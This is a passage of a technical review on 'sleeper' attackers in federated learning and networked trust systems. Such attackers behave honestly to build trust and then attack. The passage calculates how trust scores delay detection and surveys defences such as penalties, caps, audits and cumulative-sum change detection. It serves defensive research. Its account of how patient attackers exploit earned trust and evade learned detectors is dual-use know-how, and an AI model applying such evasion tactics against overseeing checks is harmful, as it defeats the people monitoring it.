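The other is a collusion score, which is 1 divided by the absolute difference between the average trust of honest devices and that of malicious ones. If honest devices average 0.8 and attackers 0.2, the score is 1/0.6, or about 1.7, and it is the same if the averages are swapped. So although Padia and colleagues used the true labels to compute the score, it doesn't show whether the network trusts honest devices more than attackers or the reverse.

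Padia and colleagues acknowledge that training with true labels is unrealistic. Palit treats each client's trustworthiness as hidden, which is more natural because the sleeper's whole advantage is that nobody can observe its intentions.

### What a stronger test would need

Comparison runs would be the most useful addition to the experiment. In one, devices that had earned no trust would launch the same attack in the first episode, which would show how much the dormant phase adds to the attack's effect. Another would have no attackers and would count how many honest devices are wrongly flagged at the threshold.

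Researchers should also run the network with a fixed committee and with actions picked at random. McFadden and colleagues recommend the random comparison because part of a learned defender's success may come from the system around it. In one of their own experiments, on disguising malware, programs that acted at random achieved much of what trained ones did. Something similar may have happened here. Q-learning scored a perfect 1.00 against the Byzantine attack with its table still almost empty, which suggests that the score came mostly from the trust formula.

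The defenders would also need better actions, such as holding back a sudden wave of complaints or reducing the weight of one device's reports about another. If they still failed with these actions available, the case for blaming the learning would be much stronger.

The attack should vary from run to run, because a defender might otherwise just learn when the sleepers activate. Padia and colleagues always activate them at episode 25, and concede that attackers who chose when to activate could do more damage. Che and colleagues define such an attacker for federated learning. It knows the defence and the trust rule, behaves well while the model is improving quickly, and turns malicious once training is nearly finished. A good test would include attackers like that, activation times not used in the defender's training, and some runs in which no sleeper ever activates.

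A defender's score against the attacker it trained on is a poor guide to how it will do against a new one. McFadden and colleagues trained a defender for a simulated company network against an attacker that headed straight for the most important server. The defender scored −19 against that attacker, where 0 is perfect, and −104 against one that tried to take over the whole network on the way to the server.

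The defender should have no access to the true labels after training, and the researchers should use them only to score it. They should also publish the details that determine how the simulation behaves: how much each observation changes α and β, whether trust carries over between episodes, how an attack on a device's trust alters its record, and how 16 learners settle on one committee size.

Finally, the results should cover at least 20 seeds and give the number of sleepers and honest devices flagged in each episode, since F1 doesn't distinguish flagging nobody from flagging everybody. Those counts would also give the detection delay, which Padia and colleagues don't report. If the system caught only one or two of the five sleepers by the end, the delay for the others was longer than the 75 episodes left after the attack began.

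## How earned trust delays detection

An activated sleeper's trust score takes time to fall, even if the defender correctly records every bad act. The delay depends on how the score weights earlier good behaviour, and is easy to calculate for the common formulas.

### How many bad acts it takes

Padia and colleagues used a Beta score that starts at α = β = 8, with a threshold of 0.45. This example assumes that a good act adds 1 to α and a bad act adds 1 to β. A newcomer that only misbehaves falls below the threshold after two bad acts, with a score of 8/18, or 0.444. A sleeper with 25 good acts starts its attack with a score of 33/41, or 0.80, and falls below the threshold only after 33 bad acts. With 100 good acts, it takes 125 bad acts.

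After g good acts, the detector flags a sleeper only once its bad acts exceed 1.78 + 1.22g. Each good act lets the sleeper commit about 1.2 more bad acts before detection, and the sleeper can perform as many good acts as it likes before attacking.

A moving average limits the delay. If a participant with a trust of 1 scores 0 in every round, its trust after k rounds is λ^k. With λ = 0.9, that falls below 0.45 in the eighth round. A sleeper that was honest for 1,000 rounds stays above 0.45 no longer than one that was honest for 50, because both start very close to 1. But trust also recovers quickly. A participant whose trust is 0 reaches 1 − λ^k after k good rounds, so it is back above 0.45 after six.

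| Trust rule | Record so far | Bad acts to fall below 0.45, if the record is all good | Good acts to get back to 0.45, if the record is all bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta | 25 acts | 33 | 19 |
| Beta | 100 acts | 125 | 81 |
| Beta | 2,500 acts | 3,058 | 2,044 |
| Moving average, λ = 0.5 | Any long record | 2 | 1 |
| Moving average, λ = 0.9 | Any long record | 8 | 6 |
| Moving average, λ = 0.99 | Any long record | 80 | 60 |

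A Beta score with a forgetting factor behaves like a moving average. If the counts of good and bad acts shrink by a tenth each round, neither can exceed 10, however long the participant has taken part. Starting from α = β = 8, a sleeper then falls below the threshold after 10 bad rounds, and a participant with an all-bad record recovers after five good ones. Other systems use a sliding window, which counts only the most recent observations. With a window of 20, the sleeper falls below the threshold after 12 bad rounds, and the participant with an all-bad record recovers after nine good ones.

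### Long memory protects sleepers, short memory forgives offenders

The last two columns of the table rise and fall together. A longer memory keeps repeat offenders out for longer, but it also gives sleepers more time before they are caught. A shorter memory has the opposite effects.

*An Efficient Recommendation Filtering-based Trust Model for Securing Internet of Things* (Ziauddin, Rabbi and colleagues, 2025) describes the problems with basing trust scores on a short period of behaviour. If recent behaviour counts for a lot, a malicious service provider can regain a good score with a few honest transactions, while a reliable one can lose its good score over a few technical faults. A window of fixed duration may also contain hardly any ratings of a device that is seldom active. The proposed system adjusts the window to the number of transactions and damps sudden changes in the score. The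 paper reports about 44% better accuracy than existing methods at detecting on-off attackers. However, damping helps a sleeper avoid early detection, because its score falls more slowly once it starts to attack.

Raising the threshold helps more than changing λ. With λ = 0.9 and a threshold of 0.8 instead of 0.45, a fully trusted participant falls below the threshold after three bad rounds, and a fully distrusted one needs 16 good rounds to get back above it. However, an honest client whose unusual data make it look bad in one round out of five would also keep dropping below the threshold, because its average score is 0.8.

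### Do sleepers exploit recency?

Shortening the memory by lowering λ from 0.99 to 0.5 cuts the delay from 80 bad rounds to two. This also counts against the view of Padia and colleagues that sleepers succeed because trust systems favour recent behaviour. If that were the weakness, a shorter memory would make the attack last longer.

Their account of the attack fits this better than their diagnosis does. They write that sleepers use their accumulated reputation to do as much damage as possible "before trust penalties accumulate", which describes a score that falls slowly.

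A short memory can also let an excluded sleeper return sooner. It makes honest devices easier to discredit too, because a burst of false complaints can outweigh years of good work. In the simulation, the honest devices were discredited even though they, like the sleepers, had behaved well for 25 episodes.

As remedies, Padia and colleagues suggest periodic trust resets, which discard history, as well as longer memory, which keeps it. A reset to α = β = 8 would reduce the 125 bad acts to two, but it would also erase the record of every known offender. A long history is still useful if the defender compares old behaviour with new instead of combining everything into one score.

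### Making trust quicker to lose than to gain

The obvious remedy is to make penalties larger than rewards. *FLARE* adds a small fixed amount to a client's reputation for good behaviour and subtracts a larger one for suspicious behaviour.

With a reward of 0.01 for each good round and a penalty of 0.1 for each suspicious one, a client at the maximum trust score of 1 falls below 0.45 after six suspicious rounds and then needs 60 good ones to get back to 1. An on-off attacker loses trust over time if it misbehaves in more than one round out of 11, but so does an honest client that the server wrongly suspects that often. The ratio of penalty to reward therefore has to suit the detector's false-alarm rate, which is hard to know in advance when honest clients have very different data.

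*FLARE* also adjusts the threshold during training. Its formula lowers the threshold when the server has recently received many suspicious updates. This seems backwards for sleepers, because a group that activated together would make the test more lenient.

Kang and Wu (2014), in *A Trust-based Pollution Attack Prevention Scheme in Peer-to-Peer Streaming Networks*, worked out a condition for how steep the penalty has to be. In these networks, viewers pass pieces of video to one another, and attackers send corrupted pieces. Each viewer calculates its trust in another as:

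trust = e^(−ρp) × c/(c+η)

Here c is the number of clean pieces received from the other viewer and p the number of corrupted ones. The constant η sets how slowly trust builds up and ρ sets how sharply it falls. Kang and Wu call a score resistant to on-off attacks if sending some number of corrupted pieces always costs more trust than sending the same number of clean ones would gain. They derive the condition:

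ρ > ln(1 + 1/η)

The proof applies only when the sender already has a fairly long clean record. With η = 10, ρ just above the limit and only one clean piece on record, a second clean piece would raise trust about nine times as much as a corrupted one would lower it. This restriction hardly matters for sleepers, because they deliberately build long clean records.

In their simulations, Kang and Wu set η = 1 and ρ = ln 2, which is exactly at the limit, so each corrupted piece halves the sender's trust. A sender with 100 clean pieces has a trust of 0.99, which drops to 0.50 after one corrupted piece and to 0.25 after two. However long its clean record, a sender falls below the threshold by its third corrupted piece, or by its second if the threshold is 0.45. When an attacker alternated clean and corrupted pieces, its trust fell below 0.1 within 10 transactions, while a simple ratio of clean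 pieces to all pieces stayed above 0.5.

Detection can still be slow when the condition is met. With η = 10 and ρ = 0.1, the same sender with 100 clean pieces would fall below 0.45 only after eight corrupted ones.

Good behaviour cannot undo such a steep penalty. After two corrupted pieces the first factor is 1/4, so trust stays at or below 0.25 even if the sender never errs again. This would be harsh on honest viewers, because a congested network can damage a piece they sent correctly. Kang and Wu therefore let old observations fade, bad ones more slowly than good ones. If the count of bad pieces shrank by 1% per round, a sender with two of them would be excluded for at least 55 rounds.

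They also use two thresholds. A viewer refuses anyone below 0.5, accepts anyone above 0.9, and deals with those in between half the time. In their simulation, this gave viewers a higher data rate than a single threshold of 0.8, and the advantage grew as the network got worse.

### Shrinking the record after confirmed misconduct

Another way to make trust fall faster is to reduce the good evidence already counted. The trust rule of Padia and colleagues does this after confirmed misconduct, though they don't say by how much. If each confirmed bad act halves α and adds 1 to β, the trust score of a sleeper with 100 good acts falls from 0.93 to 0.86, 0.73, 0.55 and then 0.36. It drops below the threshold after four bad acts instead of 125. Even with 2,500 good acts, it does so after only eight, because doubling the number of good acts adds about one bad act to the delay.

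This small change is a very large improvement, but it depends on the server being able to confirm bad acts. If the server can confirm only one bad act in 20, the four confirmations take about 80 bad acts, or more if the server counts the others as good. A federated server may never be able to confirm any, because it receives updates but not the data behind them. If the server wrongly confirms a bad act, an honest participant with 100 good acts has to perform 54 more to rebuild its α.

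### Circuit breakers

A circuit breaker resets a participant's trust after a sudden fall, without waiting for the average to reflect it. *Achieving Trust-Based and Privacy-Preserving Customer Selection in Ubiquitous Computing* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) proposes one for a market in which people rent out the spare computing power of their phones and cars. The owners rate the customers, and each owner's trust value depends on how close their ratings are to the consensus.

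If an owner's trust falls by more than 0.5 between two readings, the system resets it to the starting value of 0.01. It also multiplies later values by 0.85 to slow recovery.

Zhang and colleagues simulated an owner that rated honestly for five tasks, reached a trust of 0.8165 and then gave a false rating. Without the breaker, its trust dropped sharply but recovered to 0.8045 after four more tasks. With the breaker, the sixth task triggered the reset, and trust then rose slowly.

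The breaker helps most against an attacker that wants to attack again. It can't prevent the first false rating, and a sleeper may need only one good opportunity. It also misses any attack that lowers the score by less than 0.5 at a time. If the score is a slow average with λ = 0.9, one bad round can lower trust by at most 0.1, so the breaker would never trip. The defender has to apply it to the raw observations or to a much faster average. But raw observations are noisy, and an honest participant with one very bad reading would lose its whole record.

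### Caps on trust

A cap limits how much good behaviour counts in a participant's favour. If the defender stops counting good acts once α reaches 20, a sleeper falls below 0.45 after 17 bad acts, whether it had behaved well 12 or 2,500 times.

The cap can also hurt honest participants, because bad marks keep adding up after good ones have stopped counting. If the detector wrongly marks an honest participant in 2% of rounds, that participant will have collected 17 bad marks after about 850 rounds and will fall below the threshold too. A defender who caps α therefore also has to let old bad marks fade.

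*Fast, Private, and Protected* goes further and starts every client at the maximum reputation of 1. A sleeper gains nothing by waiting, since its reputation cannot rise above a newcomer's. The drawback is that newcomers get full trust without earning it.

The penalties in this system are also mild. A bad round multiplies the reputation of everyone who trained in it by 0.85, and a good round multiplies it by 1.2, so one good round more than makes up for a bad one. Mild penalties avoid punishing honest clients heavily for training alongside an attacker, but they also help on-off attackers. The system relies mainly on discarding damaged rounds, which it does when the average error that clients report rises by more than 25%.

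### Random audits

Unlike the repairs so far, random audits make the delay independent of any score. The server picks some contributions at random and checks them thoroughly, for example by having a trusted machine repeat the work. If it audits 5% of contributions and excludes anyone it catches cheating, an attacker gets through 20 bad acts on average before being caught, and has about a 5% chance of getting through 60. These figures apply equally to a newcomer and to a sleeper with 2,500 good acts.

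These averages hold only if the server audits everyone equally often. If it saves effort by auditing trusted participants at a rate of only 1%, a sleeper commits an average of 100 bad acts by the time it is caught, so it regains the advantage of being trusted.

An auditor must also be able to tell good work from bad. This is possible when a device validates a transaction that others can look up. In federated learning, the auditor would need the client's private data, and even then could only check that the client had done the computation correctly, not that the data were genuine.

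### How Secure-CHG responds to strategic dormancy

In June 2026, Che and colleagues named the sleeper's strategy in federated learning "adaptive strategic dormancy". In their definition, the attacker relies on the inertia of its accumulated trust. This is the long-memory explanation rather than the one Padia and colleagues give.

The Secure-CHG defence works in two stages. While the model is improving quickly, the server compares the clients' updates and rejects those that point away from the group. It then removes roughly the lowest-scoring quarter of the clients that remain. The filter does this even if every client is honest, so it excludes some honest clients in each early round.

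The server changes methods when the model's improvement in a round drops below half of its recent average. Comparing updates no longer works well by then, so the server uses each client's "hardness", meaning the model's error on that client's own training data. Che and colleagues expect this error to stay high for attackers, because wrong labels conflict with what the model has learned from other clients. The server multiplies part of each client's update by that client's hardness and uses the result to estimate how much the client contributed to the round.

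Trust comes in at the end. Each client's long-term trust is a moving average of its contributions with λ = 0.9, and its weight in the next model is:

weight = current contribution + m × (its trust − average trust)

The server sets negative weights to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. Because the formula adds the record to the current contribution, a client with an above-average record keeps some weight even in a round where its contribution is zero. With ten clients, the average trust is 0.1. Suppose a sleeper has a trust of 0.15 and m is 0.5 (the paper gives no value). In its first bad round, its trust drops to 0.135 and its weight is 0.5 × 0.035, or just under 2%, compared with 10% for an average client. By the fourth bad round, its weight is zero. The sleeper therefore keeps little influence, provided the server recognises the bad contributions.

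In *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation*, Sheikhi, Kostakos and Loven (2025) multiply each client's reputation by an outlier score instead of adding the two. The server scores each update between 0 and 1 based on its distance from the centre of the group. An update that lies far enough out gets no weight, however good the client's record. In their tests on data from a 5G network, the combined method reached 98.66% accuracy, compared with 84.77% for the outlier check alone and 78.52% for reputation alone. Reputation alone did worst even though the attacks they list do not include a sleeper.

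Che and colleagues tested Secure-CHG on small colour photographs, with two of ten clients labelling dogs as cats. These are the averages for rounds 21 to 50:

| Defence | Attack success | Accuracy on dogs | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.12% | 19.52% | 60.45% |
| Early filters only | 33.06% | 35.79% | 61.29% |
| Contribution estimate only | 67.31% | 0.01% | 52.62% |
| Secure-CHG | 18.84% | 49.87% | 60.50% |

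The third row shows a general risk of trust scores. Without the early filters, the attackers got high contribution scores while they were attacking, and the defence performed worse than no defence at all. They didn't have to behave well to earn those scores, because the server was measuring the wrong thing.

Secure-CHG also reduced the success rate of a backdoor attack from 23.43% to 9.38%. For an attack on a model that finds defects in steel, it reduced the rate from 40.83% to 24.88%. It made almost no difference on medical images (8.88%, against 9.47% without a defence).

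These results are encouraging for defence against attacks that continue late into training, but Che and colleagues describe no experiment in which the attackers first behave honestly, so their proposed defence against strategic dormancy remains untested against it. Such a test might also expose a weakness in the defence. Clients calculate their own hardness and report it to the server, which cannot check it, so an attacker that knows the defence has an incentive to lie. Honest clients with difficult data may also have high hardness, as Che and colleagues acknowledge.

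### When sleepers rate other participants

Earned trust does a second kind of harm because many systems in which participants rate one another give more weight to ratings from trusted participants. This is sensible as long as trust reflects honesty, but once sleepers activate, their false ratings count for more than a newcomer's would.

In an example network of 11 honest devices and 5 sleepers, each device's trust is the average of the others' ratings, weighted by each rater's trust. At first, every device rates every other 0.9, allowing for the occasional fault, so all have a trust of 0.9. The sleepers then activate and rate every honest device 0 and each other 1. They do nothing else wrong, so the honest devices keep rating them 0.9.

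After one round, the honest devices are down to 0.60. Their ratings now count for less, so the devices drop to 0.51 in the next round, then to 0.47, and in the fourth round they fall just below the threshold of 0.45. They eventually settle at about 0.43, while the sleepers never go below 0.92. Five sleepers can discredit 11 honest devices because ratings are weighted by trust. If every rating had counted equally, the honest devices would have stayed at 0.60, well above the threshold.

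The same kind of reversal led to the F1 scores of 0.11 to 0.16 in the experiment by Padia and colleagues, although their damage formula ignores the sleepers' own trust.

The sleepers in this example also keep their good scores because nobody penalises them for false ratings. Kang and Wu's system has no such penalty either. In one of their simulations, attackers that sent clean video while recommending a polluter gained trust throughout. Kang and Wu considered a penalty unnecessary because viewers would soon discover the polluter themselves and could still use its accomplices' clean video.

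Their system does limit the damage in another way. Each viewer weights recommendations by its own experience with the recommender, so false ratings of an honest recommender don't reduce that recommender's influence. A viewer also relies more on its own experience of a sender as that experience grows. With the settings in their simulations, this experience counts for half after one transaction and for 90% after nine. New viewers have no such experience and depend entirely on what others tell them.

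Zhang and colleagues penalise false ratings by lowering the trust of anyone whose rating is far from the consensus. This works while honest raters have most of the weight in the consensus. If sleepers have earned enough trust to move the consensus, honest raters lose trust instead.

Clients in federated learning don't usually rate each other, but the problem can still arise. In *Fast, Private, and Protected*, the server judges each round by the errors that selected clients report, and it prefers to select clients with good reputations. A trusted sleeper could misreport its error, which might lead the server to discard a good round and penalise the honest clients who trained in it.

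## What a learned defence can and cannot learn from honest behaviour

Because trust scores fall slowly once a sleeper attacks, a defender would much rather recognise the sleeper beforehand. Learned defences seem suited to this, since they can pick up patterns that nobody thought to write into a formula. But in the dormant phase there may be no pattern to find, for a simple reason:

1. A perfect sleeper's dormant behaviour has the same distribution as honest behaviour, so any sequence of actions is equally likely from a sleeper and from an honest participant.
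2. A detector sees only behaviour.
3. So no detector, however its designers trained it, can tell the two apart before activation.

The conclusion follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

odds of a sleeper after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | sleeper) / P(evidence | honest)

If honest devices and dormant sleepers are equally likely to produce the observed behaviour, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. A detector that wrongly flags 10% of honest devices will then catch 10% of the sleepers, which is no better than picking devices at random. A bigger network or more data doesn't help. Labelled examples from earlier attacks don't help either, because the dormant sleepers in them look just like the honest devices.

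### Where the argument can fail

Attackers may imitate honest clients imperfectly. A hijacked phone needs little imitation, since it can keep running the normal software on its owner's data. Creating convincing fake clients is harder, because each one needs realistic data.

A sleeper can also stand out by making too few mistakes. Suppose that honest devices make a mistake in 2% of rounds and sleepers never do. An honest device has only a 13% chance of getting through 100 rounds without a mistake, so a spotless record multiplies the odds that a device is a sleeper by about 7.5. But if 1% of devices are sleepers, a device with a spotless record still has only about a 7% chance of being one, and a defender who excluded every such device would lose 13% of the honest ones. The clue disappears if sleepers make mistakes at the same rate as honest devices.

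Sleepers also have to look honest as a group. Five clients with one owner may each behave normally but go offline at the same times or train on overlapping data. The defenders that Padia and colleagues trained could hardly have detected these patterns, because they received summary figures for the network and no histories of individual devices.

Looking beyond behaviour is usually easier. A defender may know when someone created an account, who vouches for a device, or where its data came from. Such records can expose fake clients however well they behave, but they are less useful against hijacked devices, which have genuine identities and histories. Collecting them also reduces the privacy that federated learning is meant to protect.

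A defender can also use a decoy to trap an attacker. *Network Defense is Not a Game* (Molina-Markham, Winder and Ridley, 2021) describes a simulated computer network in which the defender can move a machine to a decoy network, and receives a larger reward for trapping an attacker there than for cutting it off. A decoy reveals nothing about a sleeper that stays dormant, but it might prompt one to activate where it can do no harm.

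### How a detector becomes falsely certain

A detector that ignores the possibility of sleepers does worse than remain uncertain about them. Suppose that 30% of participants are bad and that honest ones never misbehave. The detector assumes that bad participants misbehave 20% of the time, so the chance that one of them produces 25 clean acts in a row is 0.8^25, or about 0.4%. After 25 clean acts, it puts the chance that a participant is bad at:

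0.3 × 0.8^25 / (0.3 × 0.8^25 + 0.7) ≈ 0.16%

Now suppose that the detector divides the same 30% into 25% ordinary attackers and 5% perfect sleepers:

| Clean acts | Chance of a bad participant, if the detector ignores sleepers | Chance of an ordinary attacker, if it allows for sleepers | Chance of a sleeper, if it allows for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 25% | 5% |
| 5 | 12% | 9.8% | 6.0% |
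| 10 | 4.4% | 3.5% | 6.4% |
| 25 | 0.16% | 0.13% | 6.7% |
| 50 | 0.0006% | 0.0005% | 6.7% |

A clean record never lowers the probability of a sleeper, and raises it slightly by ruling out ordinary attackers. Both detectors calculate correctly, but the one that ignores sleepers assigns a higher probability to honesty after every clean act, so more data makes its error worse.

The difference between a 0.16% risk and a 6.7% risk can change a decision. If a bad participant in a trusted position does 100 times as much harm as an honest one does good, only the smaller risk is worth taking.

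False certainty also delays detection. Suppose honest participants misbehave 2% of the time, and each bad act multiplies the odds that a participant is bad by ten. After 100 clean acts, the detector that ignores sleepers needs ten bad acts in a row before it rates the participant as more likely to be bad than honest.

A learned detector can learn the same mistake without anyone programming it in. If every attacker in its training data misbehaves early, then in those data a long clean record is strong evidence of honesty, and the detector will learn to rely on it.

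### A defence that tracks beliefs

The trust-aware deep Q-network that Palit proposed in October 2025 keeps a belief of this kind about each client. In every round, the server updates the probability that a client is malicious:

new belief ∝ P(latest observation | malicious) × old belief

It does the same for "benign" and rescales the two to add up to 1. As written, the rule has no term for a client that turns from benign to malicious between rounds, though one would be easy to add. In the example where honest clients never misbehave, allowing a 1% chance of turning malicious each round would keep the estimated probability that a client is malicious from falling below about 4%, however long its clean record.

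The server multiplies each client's update by a trust score, which changes like this:

new trust = old trust × (1 − 0.3A + 0.2C)

Here A measures how anomalous the client's update is, and C measures how much it contributes. If both run from 0 to 1, the worst round cuts trust by 30%, and three such rounds take it from 1 to 0.34. As in *Fast, Private, and Protected*, every client starts at the maximum of 1, so a sleeper gains no trust by waiting. If the anomaly signals were good, it would lose influence quickly once it attacked.

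In Palit's tests, the signals were poor. Ten clients trained a model to classify small photographs, with five taking part in each round and a fifth of them malicious. The attackers tried to plant a backdoor. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Round | Accuracy | Backdoor success | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.54% | 1.07% | 0.73 |
| 10 | 41.95% | 20.44% | 0.63 |
| 25 | 56.41% | 22.64% | 0.48 |
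| 50 | 62.27% | 42.89% | 0.50 |

ROC-AUC is the chance that the detector ranks a randomly chosen attacker as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest client, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Palit says the defence is robust because evidence builds up over the rounds. In this table, however, detection gets worse and the backdoor gets stronger as evidence accumulates.

In a separate comparison of controllers, the deep Q-network reached 61.48% accuracy, and the backdoor succeeded 41.35% of the time. A controller that acted at random had a lower backdoor success rate, 36.11%, but its model had barely learned anything, with only 16.28% accuracy on ten classes. The experiments do not compare the deep Q-network with plain averaging, so it is hard to say how much protection it added.

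None of the attacks in the settings begins with an honest phase, so the defence remains untested against sleepers. The simulator reassigns the malicious role each round, using a "vulnerability score". If that made some clients honest in one round and malicious in the next, it would help explain why their records were of so little use. It still wouldn't test the defence against an attacker that builds up a good record on purpose.

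### What goes wrong after activation

A learned defence might recover if it learned quickly once the attack began, but an honest period prepares it poorly. Until the sleepers activate, a Q-learner has no experience of what works against them. A neural network will still produce estimates for the new situation, but it has to extrapolate from the honest period.

The learner may also have nearly stopped experimenting by then. By the end of training, the three defenders that failed against sleepers chose only 5% of their actions at random. With three actions available, a defender at that rate tries each of the two it doesn't currently favour fewer than twice, on average, in a 100-step episode.

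Old experience also hinders learning once the attack begins. A deep Q-network stores past steps and trains on random samples of them. The network that Padia and colleagues used could store 10,000 steps, the length of a sleeper run, so it never discarded any. When the sleepers activated, all 2,500 stored steps came from the honest period. One episode later, a typical training batch of 64 steps contained two or three from the attack. Even at the end of the run, a quarter of the stored steps came from before the attack.

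These obstacles probably weren't the main reason those defenders failed, since none of their actions clearly helped. The obstacles would matter more for a defender with better actions. Such a defender could discard old data and experiment more when an attack begins, but it would first have to notice the attack and then try unproven responses on a live system.

### Good results can hide a weak defence

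A defender may learn nothing useful from an attacker's good behaviour, even when it knows who the attacker is. Sun and Wang (2026) proved this in *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks* for a team of agents under a central controller. The controller plans an action for every agent, but compromised agents can replace their own planned actions. The controller sees the plan and the resulting reward, but not the replacement actions.

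Sun and Wang measure the controller's performance by its regret, which is how far it falls short of a benchmark over K episodes. Their benchmark, v*, is the highest return that any policy can guarantee against the worst possible attack. They define two kinds of regret:

- Return regret, the more ordinary kind, is the sum of v* − m_k over all episodes, where m_k is the expected return of the policy in episode k against the attack that actually took place.
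- Security regret is the sum of v* − W_k, where W_k is the expected return of the same policy against the worst attack that could have taken place.

The proof uses two agents that each play 0 or 1. Agent 2 is compromised, and the controller may even know this. There are two possible worlds:

- In world 0, the team earns 1 if agent 2 plays 0 or agent 1 plays 0, and otherwise earns nothing.
- In world 1, the team earns 1 if agent 2 plays 0 or agent 1 plays 1, and otherwise earns nothing.

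Agent 1 can guarantee the reward by playing 0 in world 0 and 1 in world 1. But if agent 2 always plays 0, the team earns a reward of 1 in every episode whatever agent 1 does, and the controller never learns which world it is in.

If the controller has agent 1 play 0 with probability p, its security regret for that episode is 1 − p in world 0 and p in world 1. These add up to 1 per episode and 1,000 over 1,000 episodes, so the expected security regret is at least 500 in one of the worlds. Return regret is zero in both. No learning algorithm can avoid this, because the observations are identical in both worlds.

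The theorem still allows security to be learned against some attackers. Sun and Wang also give an algorithm whose security regret grows only about as fast as √K if the attacker does its worst in every episode, although there is no known efficient way to carry out one of its steps. The controller learns what to guard against by observing those attacks, which it can't do while a patient attacker is behaving honestly. These results are for control of a team, not federated learning. In either setting, a designer who already knows how the system can fail may be able to work out a safe policy without observing an attack.

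An attacker can also use the learning period to teach the defender something false. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example in which one guard protects two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target, but the attacker gains 3 from target A and 1 from target B. A defender who knows this guards A three-quarters of the time, which limits the attacker's average gain to 0.75. If the attacker behaves as though it valued both targets equally, the defender learns to split the guard's time evenly. The attacker then gains 1.5 on average by attacking A.

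Gan and colleagues proved that, in games of this type, an attacker can always get its best result by steering the defender towards the defender's worst-case strategy, which the defender could have worked out without learning anything about the attacker.

As a remedy, they suggest that the defender commit in advance to a policy that takes possible manipulation into account. For example, it could guard B only 49% of the time whenever the attacker seems to value both targets equally. To keep up the pretence, the attacker would have to attack B, gaining about 0.5, which is less than it would have got by being truthful.

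This works because the attacker has to keep behaving as it did during the learning phase. Gan and colleagues exclude attackers that change their behaviour afterwards, because the change would expose them. But a sleeper can accept being detected if it does enough damage first.

### Training against simulated sleepers

Defenders could train against simulated sleepers. This would address the missing examples, the lack of experimentation and the one-sided experience, because the designers of a simulation know who the attackers are, sleepers can activate thousands of times, and a bad response harms nobody. Dormant sleepers would still be undetectable, because the indistinguishability argument applies to every detector. But the defender could learn how much to risk on a participant with a clean record, and how to respond once an attack starts.

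Some evidence suggests that simulated attacks help. *Meta Stackelberg Game* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses them to train a defender for federated learning. The server starts with 100 or 200 real examples, generates more with a second model, and simulates training runs under many kinds of attack. Some simulated attackers learn to beat the defence. The defender learns to adjust the aggregation rule and a final clean-up of the model, then keeps adapting for a limited number of rounds in the real system.

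On small photographs, against a combination of ordinary poisoning and a backdoor, this defence averaged 69.5% accuracy and the backdoor succeeded 0.25% of the time. Plain averaging managed 31.0%, with the backdoor succeeding 82.2% of the time. The defender had met both of these attacks in its simulated training. Results against unfamiliar attacks were mixed:

- A defender that had trained against learning attackers coped well with a fixed attack it had never met.
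- A defender that had trained only on fixed attacks adapted slowly, or not at all, to attackers that learned.
- When the defender didn't know the backdoor's trigger, the backdoor still worked nearly half the time at the end of training in one test.

The main experiments include no attacker with an honest phase, and parts of the design may favour sleeper attackers. Li and colleagues assume that an adaptive attacker chooses its actions from the current state of the model alone. This covers an attacker that waits until the model is nearly finished, but not one that waits until it has earned enough trust. They also prove that the defence's performance carries over to new attacks, but only to the extent that these resemble the ones in training.

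The defender adapts for 50 of 500 rounds in one set of experiments and for 100 of 1,000 in the other. If those are the opening rounds, as seems intended, a sleeper that activated later would face a policy that had adapted to honest participants and then stopped.

Molina-Markham and colleagues report a less encouraging result. They trained defenders on a simulated network of ten machines against an attacker trying to steal data, and some defenders learned to lure the attacker into a decoy network. When the attacker mixed in actions typical of ordinary users, it usually got the data. The defender failed to learn a suitable policy despite training against this deceptive attacker. They argue that defenders should train and be tested on a wide range of networks and attackers, but they don't show that this solves the problem.

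Simulated attackers also need to respond to the defence. *Learning to evade* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that an attacker alternating between good and bad behaviour cut accuracy on handwritten digits to 26.64% under a bandit-based reputation defence, while simpler attacks left it at around 90%.

Finally, the designers have to guess how common sleepers are, and behaviour in the dormant phase cannot correct a wrong guess. After a long clean record, a detector that starts by assuming 5% sleepers will estimate 6.7%, and one that starts at 1% will estimate 1.4%, whether the network contains no sleepers or dozens. Too high a guess makes the defender withhold trust from honest participants, and a guess of zero brings back the false certainty. Records of past attacks on similar systems could inform the guess, but they will omit any sleepers that never activated.

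## Detecting the change instead of judging the record

A defender can't predict the attack from a sleeper's honest record, but can use the record to measure the participant's normal behaviour. The longer the dormant phase lasts, the more precise this measurement becomes and the more clearly a sudden switch stands out. A trust score reacts slowly to the switch because it adds past and present behaviour together, but a detector that relies on past behaviour can react quickly if it compares the two.

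Statisticians call this problem quickest change detection. Observations follow one distribution until an unknown moment and another afterwards. The aim is to raise an alarm soon after the change without raising many false ones. The best-known method is the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954.

### How the cumulative-sum test works

The test needs two probability distributions for an observation x: p0 for honest behaviour and p1 for behaviour after activation. In each round t, the defender calculates log(p1(x)/p0(x)), using natural logarithms. This number is positive if x is more typical of an attacker and negative if it is more typical of an honest participant. The defender adds it to a running total that can't fall below zero:

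S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log(p1(x)/p0(x)))

The alarm goes off when S_t exceeds a threshold h.

Suppose x measures how far a client's update lies from its usual ones. Honest updates average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and activation raises the average to 1. If both distributions are normal (bell-shaped), the logarithm simplifies to x − 0.5. The total might then develop like this:

1. The client starts with S = 0 and sends an update with x = 0.2. The sum is −0.3, so S stays at 0.
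2. The next update happens to be unusual, with x = 1.1, and S rises to 0.6.
3. An ordinary update with x = −0.4 would take the sum to −0.3, so S returns to 0.
4. The client activates. Now x averages 1, and S climbs by about 0.5 per round until it passes h.

The floor at zero makes the test useful against sleepers. Without it, S would drop by an average of 0.5 in each honest round and reach about −50 after 100 of them. The sleeper could then attack for about 100 rounds before S got back to zero. The plain Beta score has the same weakness. With the floor, a sleeper starts its attack with S close to zero whether it was honest for 50 rounds or 2,500.

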